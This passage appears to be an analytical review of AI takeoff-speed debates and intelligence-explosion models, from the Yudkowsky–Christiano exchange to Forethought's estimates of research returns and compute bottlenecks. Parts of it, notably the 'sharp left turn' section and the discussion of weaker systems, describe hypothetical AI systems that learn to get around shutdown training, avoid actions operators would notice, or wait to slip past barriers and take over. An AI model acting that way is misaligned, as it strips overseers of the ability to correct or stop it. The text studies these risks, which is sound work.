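On the middle path, the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year within three years, so a "slow" takeoff can still be abrupt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The middle path fails that stricter test because output doubles over years 8 and 9 without having doubled over any eight years before them. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he was a gradualist mainly by comparison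 with Yudkowsky.

In a slow takeoff in this sense, AI changes the world earlier than in a fast one, and has changed it more by the time superintelligence arrives. "Slow" here does not mean "a long way off" or "not very dramatic".

### The 2021 debate

In September 2021 Yudkowsky read Christiano's essay, typing objections as he went, then the two argued for several hours. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is long and often bad-tempered, but it is the best record of their disagreement.

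Yudkowsky disliked the economic measure. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He said the economy was bad at absorbing cleverness. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but then had to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI could become very capable without much effect on growth. So far he seems right about the measure. World growth has stayed in its usual range while AI agents have taken over most of the coding at the leading companies. A company's research loop could advance a long way before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

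Christiano also had a measure that fits automated research better. He said that AI will at some point make people and AI together twice as good at making further progress in AI. He meant the whole system's output, including any remaining delays, so a tool that halves the time one task takes doesn't count. He argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than only once it can double its own ability in ten seconds.

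For example, suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI contributes an eighth of a unit, and the AI's contribution doubles every year. Annual progress over the first six years is then 1.13, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. AI matches the human contribution in the fourth year, when research has already been visibly speeding up for three years. Progress doesn't jump at that point, although it soon becomes very fast.

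Yudkowsky again answered with his reactor analogy. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 is almost identical in design to one with a factor of 1.001. After ten thousand generations, the number of neutrons has fallen about 22,000-fold in the first and risen about 22,000-fold in the second. So a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one, with a tiny difference in design. He also pointed out that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI in about ten thousand years, which is almost no time by evolutionary standards.

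He was right that continuous inputs don't guarantee continuous outputs, but the reactor analogy supports Christiano more than it first appears to. The Chicago pile's multiplication factor went only slightly above 1, and its operators had plenty of time to shut it down. A process that crosses the threshold gradually grows slowly at first. A sudden explosion requires the factor to jump well past 1 or each generation to be very short. AI generations are not short yet because training runs take months, though further training of an existing model shortens them.

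### What Go showed

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for jumps was the board game Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he described a program from the AI company DeepMind that became superhuman in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. In about two years, computer Go had gone from programs that couldn't come close to beating a professional to programs far beyond any human. He wrote that most of his side of the 2008 debate had been about self-improvement, but that it wasn't needed here, because researchers had produced something that looked like an explosion by improving and simplifying the design.

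Yudkowsky took this as a point against Hanson, and he was right about the value of accumulated human knowledge, since the program played better without centuries of Go theory. But a program can practise Go on its own, without waiting for anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but argued that people had still needed centuries to learn the game.

In 2021, Christiano attributed the jump in Go programs to investment. Little money had gone into them before the work passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and it is easier to make big improvements in something that people have barely worked on. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will have spent trillions of dollars on it, and any newcomer will be competing with everything already discovered with that money. Leads in such a competitive industry are usually small. In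 a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big the jump in Go had been.

Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from outside the main effort in a large field. Huge sums went into transport before the Wright brothers flew, and into weapons before the first atomic pile, but very little of that money went into what worked. Similarly, other companies were spending billions on software while DeepMind's small AlphaGo team was almost alone in working on that problem with that much hardware. He also argued that a company can hold a lead despite competition, and gave the chip manufacturer TSMC as an example of one ahead of rivals that spend billions.

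AI has since become much more like the crowded industry Christiano described. He was also right that AI would take over AI research gradually. Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Christiano expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, and a large effect on coding speed well before anything catastrophic, and the agents of 2026 arrived in roughly that way.

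Christiano gave two conditions under which he would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture. One was a sudden surge in spending, with the field going from $100 billion of research in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. The other was people refusing, or being unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly starting to, so that a large accumulated gain arrives all at once.

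Yudkowsky made few predictions that events before the final jump could refute. He summed up his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano complained that someone who makes no different predictions in advance should not later treat ordinary events as proof. This complaint seems fair, but Yudkowsky could still be right about the jump. Because his story also allows for gradual progress beforehand, the gradual progress of the last few years is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

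### Danger without the loop

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, published two posts arguing that the danger from AI barely depends on self-improvement. One of them, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, which his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote from Soares's outline, answered critics who thought MIRI's old interest in the subject was a sign of bad judgement.

Soares and Bensinger said the critics had forgotten whom the argument was meant to persuade. Around 2008 many people thought that human-level AI was impossible, that it could never exceed people by much, or that it would bring ordinary rates of growth. Recursive self-improvement was a simple reason to think otherwise. The important conclusion, that a sufficiently smart AI would improve until it left people far behind, didn't require anyone to build a seed AI. They still thought the argument was sound, but no longer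 thought recursive self-improvement had to come before a catastrophe. If the first generally capable AI has a complicated, messy mind, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself.

A commenter objected that this made the history neater than it was, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's papers from the early 2000s support the objection, and even according to the post itself, seed AI was his top guess at the time. Soares and Bensinger are right that the growth claim doesn't depend on seed AI, but the old expectation that everything might be over in hours or weeks is harder to defend without it.

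In the other post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argued that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that they will carry over better to situations unlike its training. He expected that an AI would eventually generalise so well that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in them, but that its good behaviour would not carry over in the same way. He called this a "sharp left turn".

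His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, and it gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to do so in the conditions of the time. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception and went on enjoying food and sex rather than pursuing reproduction for its own sake. Their abilities extended to building spaceships and nuclear reactors, but their desires no longer matched what selection had favored.

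Soares then imagined an AI company that trains its systems to follow instructions, answer moral questions well and let operators switch them off. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the turn. What it learned about reasoning accurately still works in new situations, but what it learned about accepting shutdown does not. Soares argued that the many ways of learning to reason well lead to roughly the same result, because mistaken beliefs make any goal harder to achieve, while nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards those its developers intended. Being switched off also gets in the way of nearly any goal, so a more capable system has a reason to get around its training to accept shutdown.

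In a footnote he said he was not talking about recursive self-improvement, which is only one way the turn could happen. Humans left other animals behind without being able to redesign their own minds.

The argument here relies heavily on the analogy with evolution, which is a single case. Unlike natural selection, which had no foresight, developers can look for the problem and change the training, and Soares accepted that this would give them better odds than evolution had. The reverse conclusion is also arguable, because a system that already understands what people want can often apply that understanding in a new field straight away, whereas new skills usually need practice and feedback. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI works without supervision, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.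 If that distinction is the right one, the loop matters after all, because automating research means moving AI from supervised work to work on its own.

Soares also admitted that his view was inconvenient, because he thought most of the evidence that would give advance warning had already appeared, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said that good moral answers from a language model should not reassure anyone, because he had expected them. His view may be correct, but it leaves other people little evidence to check it against.

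### How much gradual progress would settle

Gradualism, if true, supports the growth claim. Christiano described AI research doubling in speed after a year, then after another six months, then three, and so on. Those intervals never add up to more than two years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who think at the speed of their own chips follows the same pattern. Unless chips or other outside inputs hold the loop back, a slow takeoff also ends in an intelligence explosion, but takes longer to get there.

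The effect on the correction claim is harder to judge. A gradual path gives people a series of weaker systems to study, and some of those should show the faults that would be disastrous in stronger ones. But the time for studying them shrinks. On Christiano's schedule the first three doublings take 21 months and the next three take less than three months, so most of what people learn has to come from early systems. People could also misread what those systems show. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that dimly grasps which of its actions its operators would object to and avoids them. The operators would probably be pleased and take this for good behaviour. Such a warning comes before the danger, but it helps only those who recognise it. The 2025 argument over a single attempt was mainly about whether weaker systems give people any real practice at aligning stronger ones.

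Gradual progress weakens the takeover claim most, because a misaligned system would face rivals nearly as capable as itself. The size of the gap depends on how fast progress is at the time. A developer six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' when capability doubles every year, 4 times when it doubles every three months, and 64 times when it doubles every month. A six-month lead can therefore be commercially ordinary at the beginning of a slow takeoff and overwhelming near the end. Yudkowsky added that rival systems would help only if somebody had managed to align them. Drexler thought a world that had prepared for unaligned superintelligent agents, and had highly capable AI security services, could withstand them.

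## 2023 to 2025: the loop written as an equation

Every version of the growth claim depends on how much harder AI research gets as it advances, and by 2022 hardly anyone had tried to measure this. The roboticist Hans Moravec had published equations for the loop in 1999 and a simpler set in 2003, and Toby Ord (2026) cites both in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. After 2022, a few researchers began using data on past AI research to estimate the numbers in such equations. Their equations came from economists who study how discoveries depend on the number of researchers.

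### A model of the whole industry

Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He wrote the report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

In Davidson's model, an AI's ability depends on its "effective compute", which is the hardware used in its training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies can raise it by buying more chips, and researchers can raise it by designing cheaper chips or finding better algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including hardware and software research, which then go faster. No single program improves itself, and Davidson allowed that the final AI might be many systems working together.

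*Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020 to define what it means for AI to do 20% of the work. AI counts as able to do a task only if switching to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

The model also relied on some very large assumptions. One was that AI's ability rises smoothly with effective compute, without sudden breakthroughs. Another was that training AI to do all tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, and would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. Those two numbers were Davidson's best guesses, and the model's results depend heavily on them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his post on the report's lessons, he expected the move from 20% to 100% of tasks to take about three years and superintelligence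 to follow within another year, but he gave a 15% chance that the move would take less than a year and a 40% chance that it would take more than five.

Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would be continuous, but pointed out that it could still be very fast. He also expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, because the research produces plenty of data, needs little contact with the physical world, and is done by the people who know best how to automate it. That prediction has held up well. He once thought the last 10% of tasks might hold back progress for a long time, but changed his mind because AI that does the other 90% would speed up research and attract much more investment.

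He also distinguished what AI can do from how much it changes the world. Regulation, caution and slow decisions would hold back the effects of AI that does what people want. A misaligned AI would wait only until it could get around those barriers, so its effects could arrive suddenly.

The trouble with the model is that it has many moving parts, and nobody could measure some of the most important ones.

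### Software on its own

In March 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth took on a smaller problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which supposes that AI does all of the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Many sceptics had argued that the loop would have to wait for new chips and factories. If better software could sustain the loop on its own, that objection would fail, and so would rules that track dangerous AI by how much hardware a developer uses.

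Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After the first two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling needs more papers because the easy discoveries have already been made, but two researchers are now writing papers. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and if it needs only one and a half times as many.

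| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (× 1.5) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. On the right-hand side of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

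### Deriving the threshold

Chan and colleagues write out the general equation, which is a standard one in the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = a × S^(1−β) × L^λ

S is the quality of AI software, L is the research labour that goes into it, and a is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

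Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = a × L^λ ÷ S^β

Suppose that people do the research and that their number doubles at a steady rate. Each doubling multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ. Progress stays steady if the bottom rises by the same factor, which happens when software doubles λ/β times in the same period. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort. Cumulative research effort eventually doubles as often as the workforce does, so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from history, before AI does any of the work.

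After full automation, the workforce consists of copies of the AI. With compute fixed, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies, so L is proportional to S. Replacing L with S gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β) = c × S^(β(r−1))

where c is another constant. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

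If β = 1 and r = 1.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of S, so each time software doubles, progress becomes 1.41 times as fast and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … sums to about 3.4, so if the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than 21 months. If r = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

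The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 in their examples, rather than β, and the same values of r then give milder results:

| r | Next doubling takes, if β = 1 | Next doubling takes, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| 1 | the same time | the same time |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 0.79 times as long |
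| 3 | 0.25 times as long | 0.63 times as long |

A loop that slows down can still be fast. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. With λ = 1, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit less than a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to the recent yearly progress of the best systems, including the gains from more hardware and spending, and it would come from AI that could already do all AI research. So if r is below 1, the loop does not accelerate, but people would still have much less time to make corrections than the word "fizzle" suggests.

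The equation also helps evaluate Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement should either peter out or explode. He was right that growth is steady only when r = 1, but when r is near 1, the growth rate changes slowly. With β = 1 and r = 1.1, software must double ten times, becoming about a thousand times better, before the pace of progress doubles. Such a loop would look steady for a long time. Eth and Davidson add that people might keep progress near a steady rate, either on purpose or by alternately panicking and relaxing, as many governments did with Covid restrictions.

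### Why the doublings have to end

Software would not really become infinitely good in 21 months. In the example with r = 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, which leaves little time to run an experiment. There must also be a limit to what software can do with a given amount of hardware, since no algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero.

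Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level, since people are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. They also expect the first AI that can automate the research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could be made much more efficient. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the limit is not close, but they don't include an estimate of how quickly r would fall on the way there.

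Training runs also take time, but if each run takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the first takes two months, then any number of runs fits into eight months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, leaving less to improve the model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but they accept that r might not be able to stay above 1 while runs keep getting shorter.

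### Estimating r

To estimate r, researchers divide the time that research effort takes to double by the time that software efficiency takes to double. Both are hard to measure. Researchers usually measure efficiency by comparing how much compute programs from different years need to reach the same level of performance. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to the same standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated a doubling about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

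Epoch AI also produced the estimate of r that Eth and Davidson rely on most. It put r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and measured research effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. It estimated that efficiency doubled about every nine months, which implies that the number of researchers doubled about every thirteen. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle, but most of those programs don't use neural networks and are a poor guide to modern AI.

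Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run, and mostly leave out new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones. They then lowered it to between about 0.5 and 2 because compute had been growing throughout the period, which would not happen in an explosion driven by software alone. In a footnote, they reluctantly give a probability of 30% to 60% that a software intelligence explosion would occur if AI took over the research, hardware stayed fixed and people did not deliberately slow it down. On this evidence, a probability of about 50% seems right, since the adjustments are larger than the gap between the best measurement and the threshold.

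Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made their own estimates of r in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges were much wider. The range for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, and the other two, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both extend below 1.

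Ho and Whitfill did not put much trust in these figures. They used publications as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that contributed a great deal to how language models connect their layers. They had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume constant progress. Economists had also designed the equation for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it works when the workforce grows a thousandfold. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill also warned that a simple correction for fixed compute would divide all their estimates by three, putting every central value below 1. They thought more statistical analysis of the same records would add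 little and proposed experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

Even with r known exactly, the timing of the speed-up depends heavily on the other parameters. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, assuming an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and no other bottlenecks. But a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

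### How large an explosion?

The threshold says nothing about how far the loop would go. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tried to answer this with a simulation. It splits the research input into labour and compute for experiments:

research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

The middle estimate for α is 0.5, so doubling labour while compute (C) stays fixed raises the research input by only 41%. The returns to research effort become r = λα/β, which is lower than before because labour is now only part of what research needs. The simulation runs many times, each time drawing its settings at random from wide ranges.

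| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra researchers working in parallel (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Full automation here means that 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. That is 900 times as much labour, but the middle estimate is that it speeds up software progress only eightfold. Part of the evidence is a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

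Forethought gets its middle value of r by correcting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. It doubles the estimate to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after training. Forethought then cuts this to 3 for the lack of new compute, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes available, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time AI takes over. The 1.4 is measured, but the corrections are mostly judgement, and making each one slightly differently could easily give 0.6 or 2.4.

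The ceiling is the least certain of the four settings. Forethought compares a human lifetime of learning, which takes perhaps 10^24 operations, with the 10^28 it guesses would be needed to train the first AI that can automate the research. It then guesses how much better a system could learn than a human brain, given more data, better teaching and fewer biological constraints. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author accepted that the uncertainty was far larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

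The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including growth in compute.

Most of the middle result comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software, so a year of software progress at eight times the old pace equals four ordinary years of AI progress, even if the loop never accelerates. At the middle settings it hardly accelerates, because each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The middle case therefore looks more like a large one-off increase in the number of researchers than like Good's chain of ever better designers. An explosion in Good's sense needs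 r to start well above 1, with the ceiling a long way off. Forethought's ranges include such cases, but the evidence for them is thinner than the headline figure of 60% suggests.

### What changed since Bostrom's formula

Bostrom had divided optimization power by recalcitrance to get the rate of change in intelligence, and the new equation has nearly the same shape. Leaving out the constant, it becomes

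dS/dt = L^λ ÷ S^(β−1)

Research labour supplies the optimization power, and the denominator is the recalcitrance. If λ is 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence corresponds to r = 0.5. In both versions, better AI does more of the research, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the workforce. The same idea is central to Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, and none of it requires a program that edits itself. In this respect the same-loop view is right, because automated research fits the growth argument and the mathematics is almost the same as for a self-editing program.

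In 2014, people who disagreed about recalcitrance could do little more than compare intuitions. People who disagree about r can now argue from data, including about which papers to count and how to measure efficiency. This hasn't settled the question, but it has made clear what evidence would help.

The drawback is that S now measures the number of AI copies the hardware can run rather than intelligence, so the equation counts a smarter AI as more copies. Yudkowsky's point that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human is a fairly strong objection to this. Chan and colleagues allow that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case the equation could undervalue gains in ability. Nobody has data on researchers more capable than people, so the size of this error is unknown.

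The other new element is a separate term for compute, which Bostrom's formula had included in its two quantities. Forethought's version sets the elasticity of substitution (how easily research labour can replace compute) to 1. At that value, extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, although each addition helps less than the last. If the true value is below 1, the available compute caps the pace of research however many AI researchers there are, and the loop could stall even with a high λ/β.

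## 2025 to 2026: whether compute and other outside inputs limit the loop

Many people who accept the rest of the growth claim doubt that extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers can't reliably predict which changes to a model will work, so they have to run experiments, which need chips that better software can't produce. If the number of chips is fixed, a large enough group of AI researchers will spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

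Davidson explained the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before arguing against it. A sceptic can accept that AI researchers would use chips better than people do, by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. But once every experiment is as good as it can be, the pace of progress depends on the hardware. Discoveries also get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments, and progress on fixed hardware slows down.

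### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal shares for compute (C) and research labour (L), it is

research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). One unit each of compute (C) and labour (L) gives one unit of output. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/L). With C held at 1, 1/L approaches zero as L grows and output approaches 2, so even trillions of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the pace of research. If the elasticity is 0.83, ρ is −0.2. The labour term again approaches zero, and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, and output has no ceiling.

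| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Epoch AI had made the objection using economists' estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson had heard that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100.

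Whitfill and Wu (2025) showed in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that any ceiling on research input eventually ends the loop. New discoveries keep getting harder, but research input cannot rise past the ceiling, so progress must slow at some point. The only exception is if discoveries get easier as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI.

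How soon progress slows depends on the elasticity. In the growth equation from the last section, with λ = 1 and β = 0.25, the loop would accelerate indefinitely at an elasticity of 1. At 0.83, progress speeds up until the labour supply is 243 times its starting level, and then slows. At 0.5, it starts to slow once labour has tripled. Automation itself may supply most of this increase in labour. Forethought's simulation assumed that full automation would multiply labour by about 900. At an elasticity of 0.83, that would immediately make research about ten times faster, but the pace would then start to fall because labour would already be past the 243-fold peak. The result would be a large one-off gain rather than an explosion.

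### What the companies bought

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company's purchases show how easily it can swap labour and compute for each other. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling.

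Their second version counted near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers are a poor substitute for them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

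The data are too limited to choose between these answers. There are only 27 yearly observations, and outsiders don't know how much compute the companies spent on research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they accept could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate also uses training compute to explain a figure derived from training compute, which pushes the answer towards zero whatever the companies did. If the first estimate described research correctly, accounting for training compute should not have changed its answer, but it changed the answer completely.

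### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks that estimates of the elasticity from the rest of the economy are a poor guide. They usually come from cases in which labour per machine varied about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was sixfold.

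Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms take time to find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory can take decades to do this, but Davidson expects that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

He also questions whether the ceilings are believable. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is now. He thinks they could do much better by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and optimising every part of the process, and he finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible. This is an intuition, but framing the question in terms of ceilings is useful because AI researchers have informed opinions about how much they could do with unlimited help, while very few have opinions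 about ρ.

Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and better software lets them run each experiment with less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic will reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson answers that the number of those the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down.

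He concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case a ceiling would matter little early on. The table only partly supports this. With a hundred times the labour, output is 6 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 at an elasticity of 1, but with a thousand times the labour, output is about three times as high at 1 as at 0.83. He put the chance that software alone would multiply effective compute by 100,000 in less than a year at 10% to 40%.

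### Improvements that need larger training runs

Davidson's point about the past ten years assumes that researchers' discoveries caused the progress, but some of it may have come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that for some innovations, the amount of compute saved depends on the size of the run.

The main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, a modern transformer needs 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to do equally well. In a run thirty times larger, it needs 26 times less. If the trend continues up to 10^23 operations, it needs more than 20,000 times less. That growth would come from larger training runs alone, without any new discovery.

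Nearly all of that 20,000-fold gain came from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is typical, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose one of the main sources of past progress. Estimates of the returns to research effort would also be too high, because they credit researchers with gains that came from bigger runs.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from those numbers. The largest experiments behind them used about 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead. If so, the objection is weaker, because AI researchers might be able to improve data and practice problems without larger runs. Epoch AI's newsletter also puts software progress at about 10 times a year, rather than the 3 times assumed in earlier estimates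 of the returns, which would make an explosion more likely. On balance its author came to think an explosion less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year. That is within the range given by Davidson, who is on the opposite side of the argument.

The same disagreement came up in May 2026 between Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Soares. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that compute constrains takeoff, and Soares replied that far more efficient designs exist. Soares is probably right that they exist, since a human brain learns with much less computation than a large training run uses. Their existence would show how far software could improve, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is about how quickly. Evolution produced the brain without any understanding, but it took hundreds of millions of years of trials. AI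 researchers would need to recognise a similarly efficient design from experiments they have enough compute to run, and a design whose advantages appear only at large scale would look unremarkable in small experiments.

Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments that would test this directly. They suggested giving researchers different compute budgets at random and checking how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If small runs are a good guide, compute is a weaker limit than sceptics think. They also wanted to measure how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share would lower their estimate of the odds of an explosion. But testing methods at the largest scale requires training runs that only a few companies can pay for.

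### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress to avoid treating a smarter AI as merely more copies of the old one. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on the tasks that AI can already do.

A software intelligence explosion needs both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the number of AI workers the chips can run) to improve fast enough. If AI can do half of the tasks and the chips can run an unlimited number of AI workers, people still have to do the other half. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, research then goes at most 6 times as fast as it would with people alone. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to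 about 130,000 times at 99%. But capability helps little without efficiency. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the chips can run only twice as many AI workers as there are human researchers, research goes at most three times as fast as with people alone.

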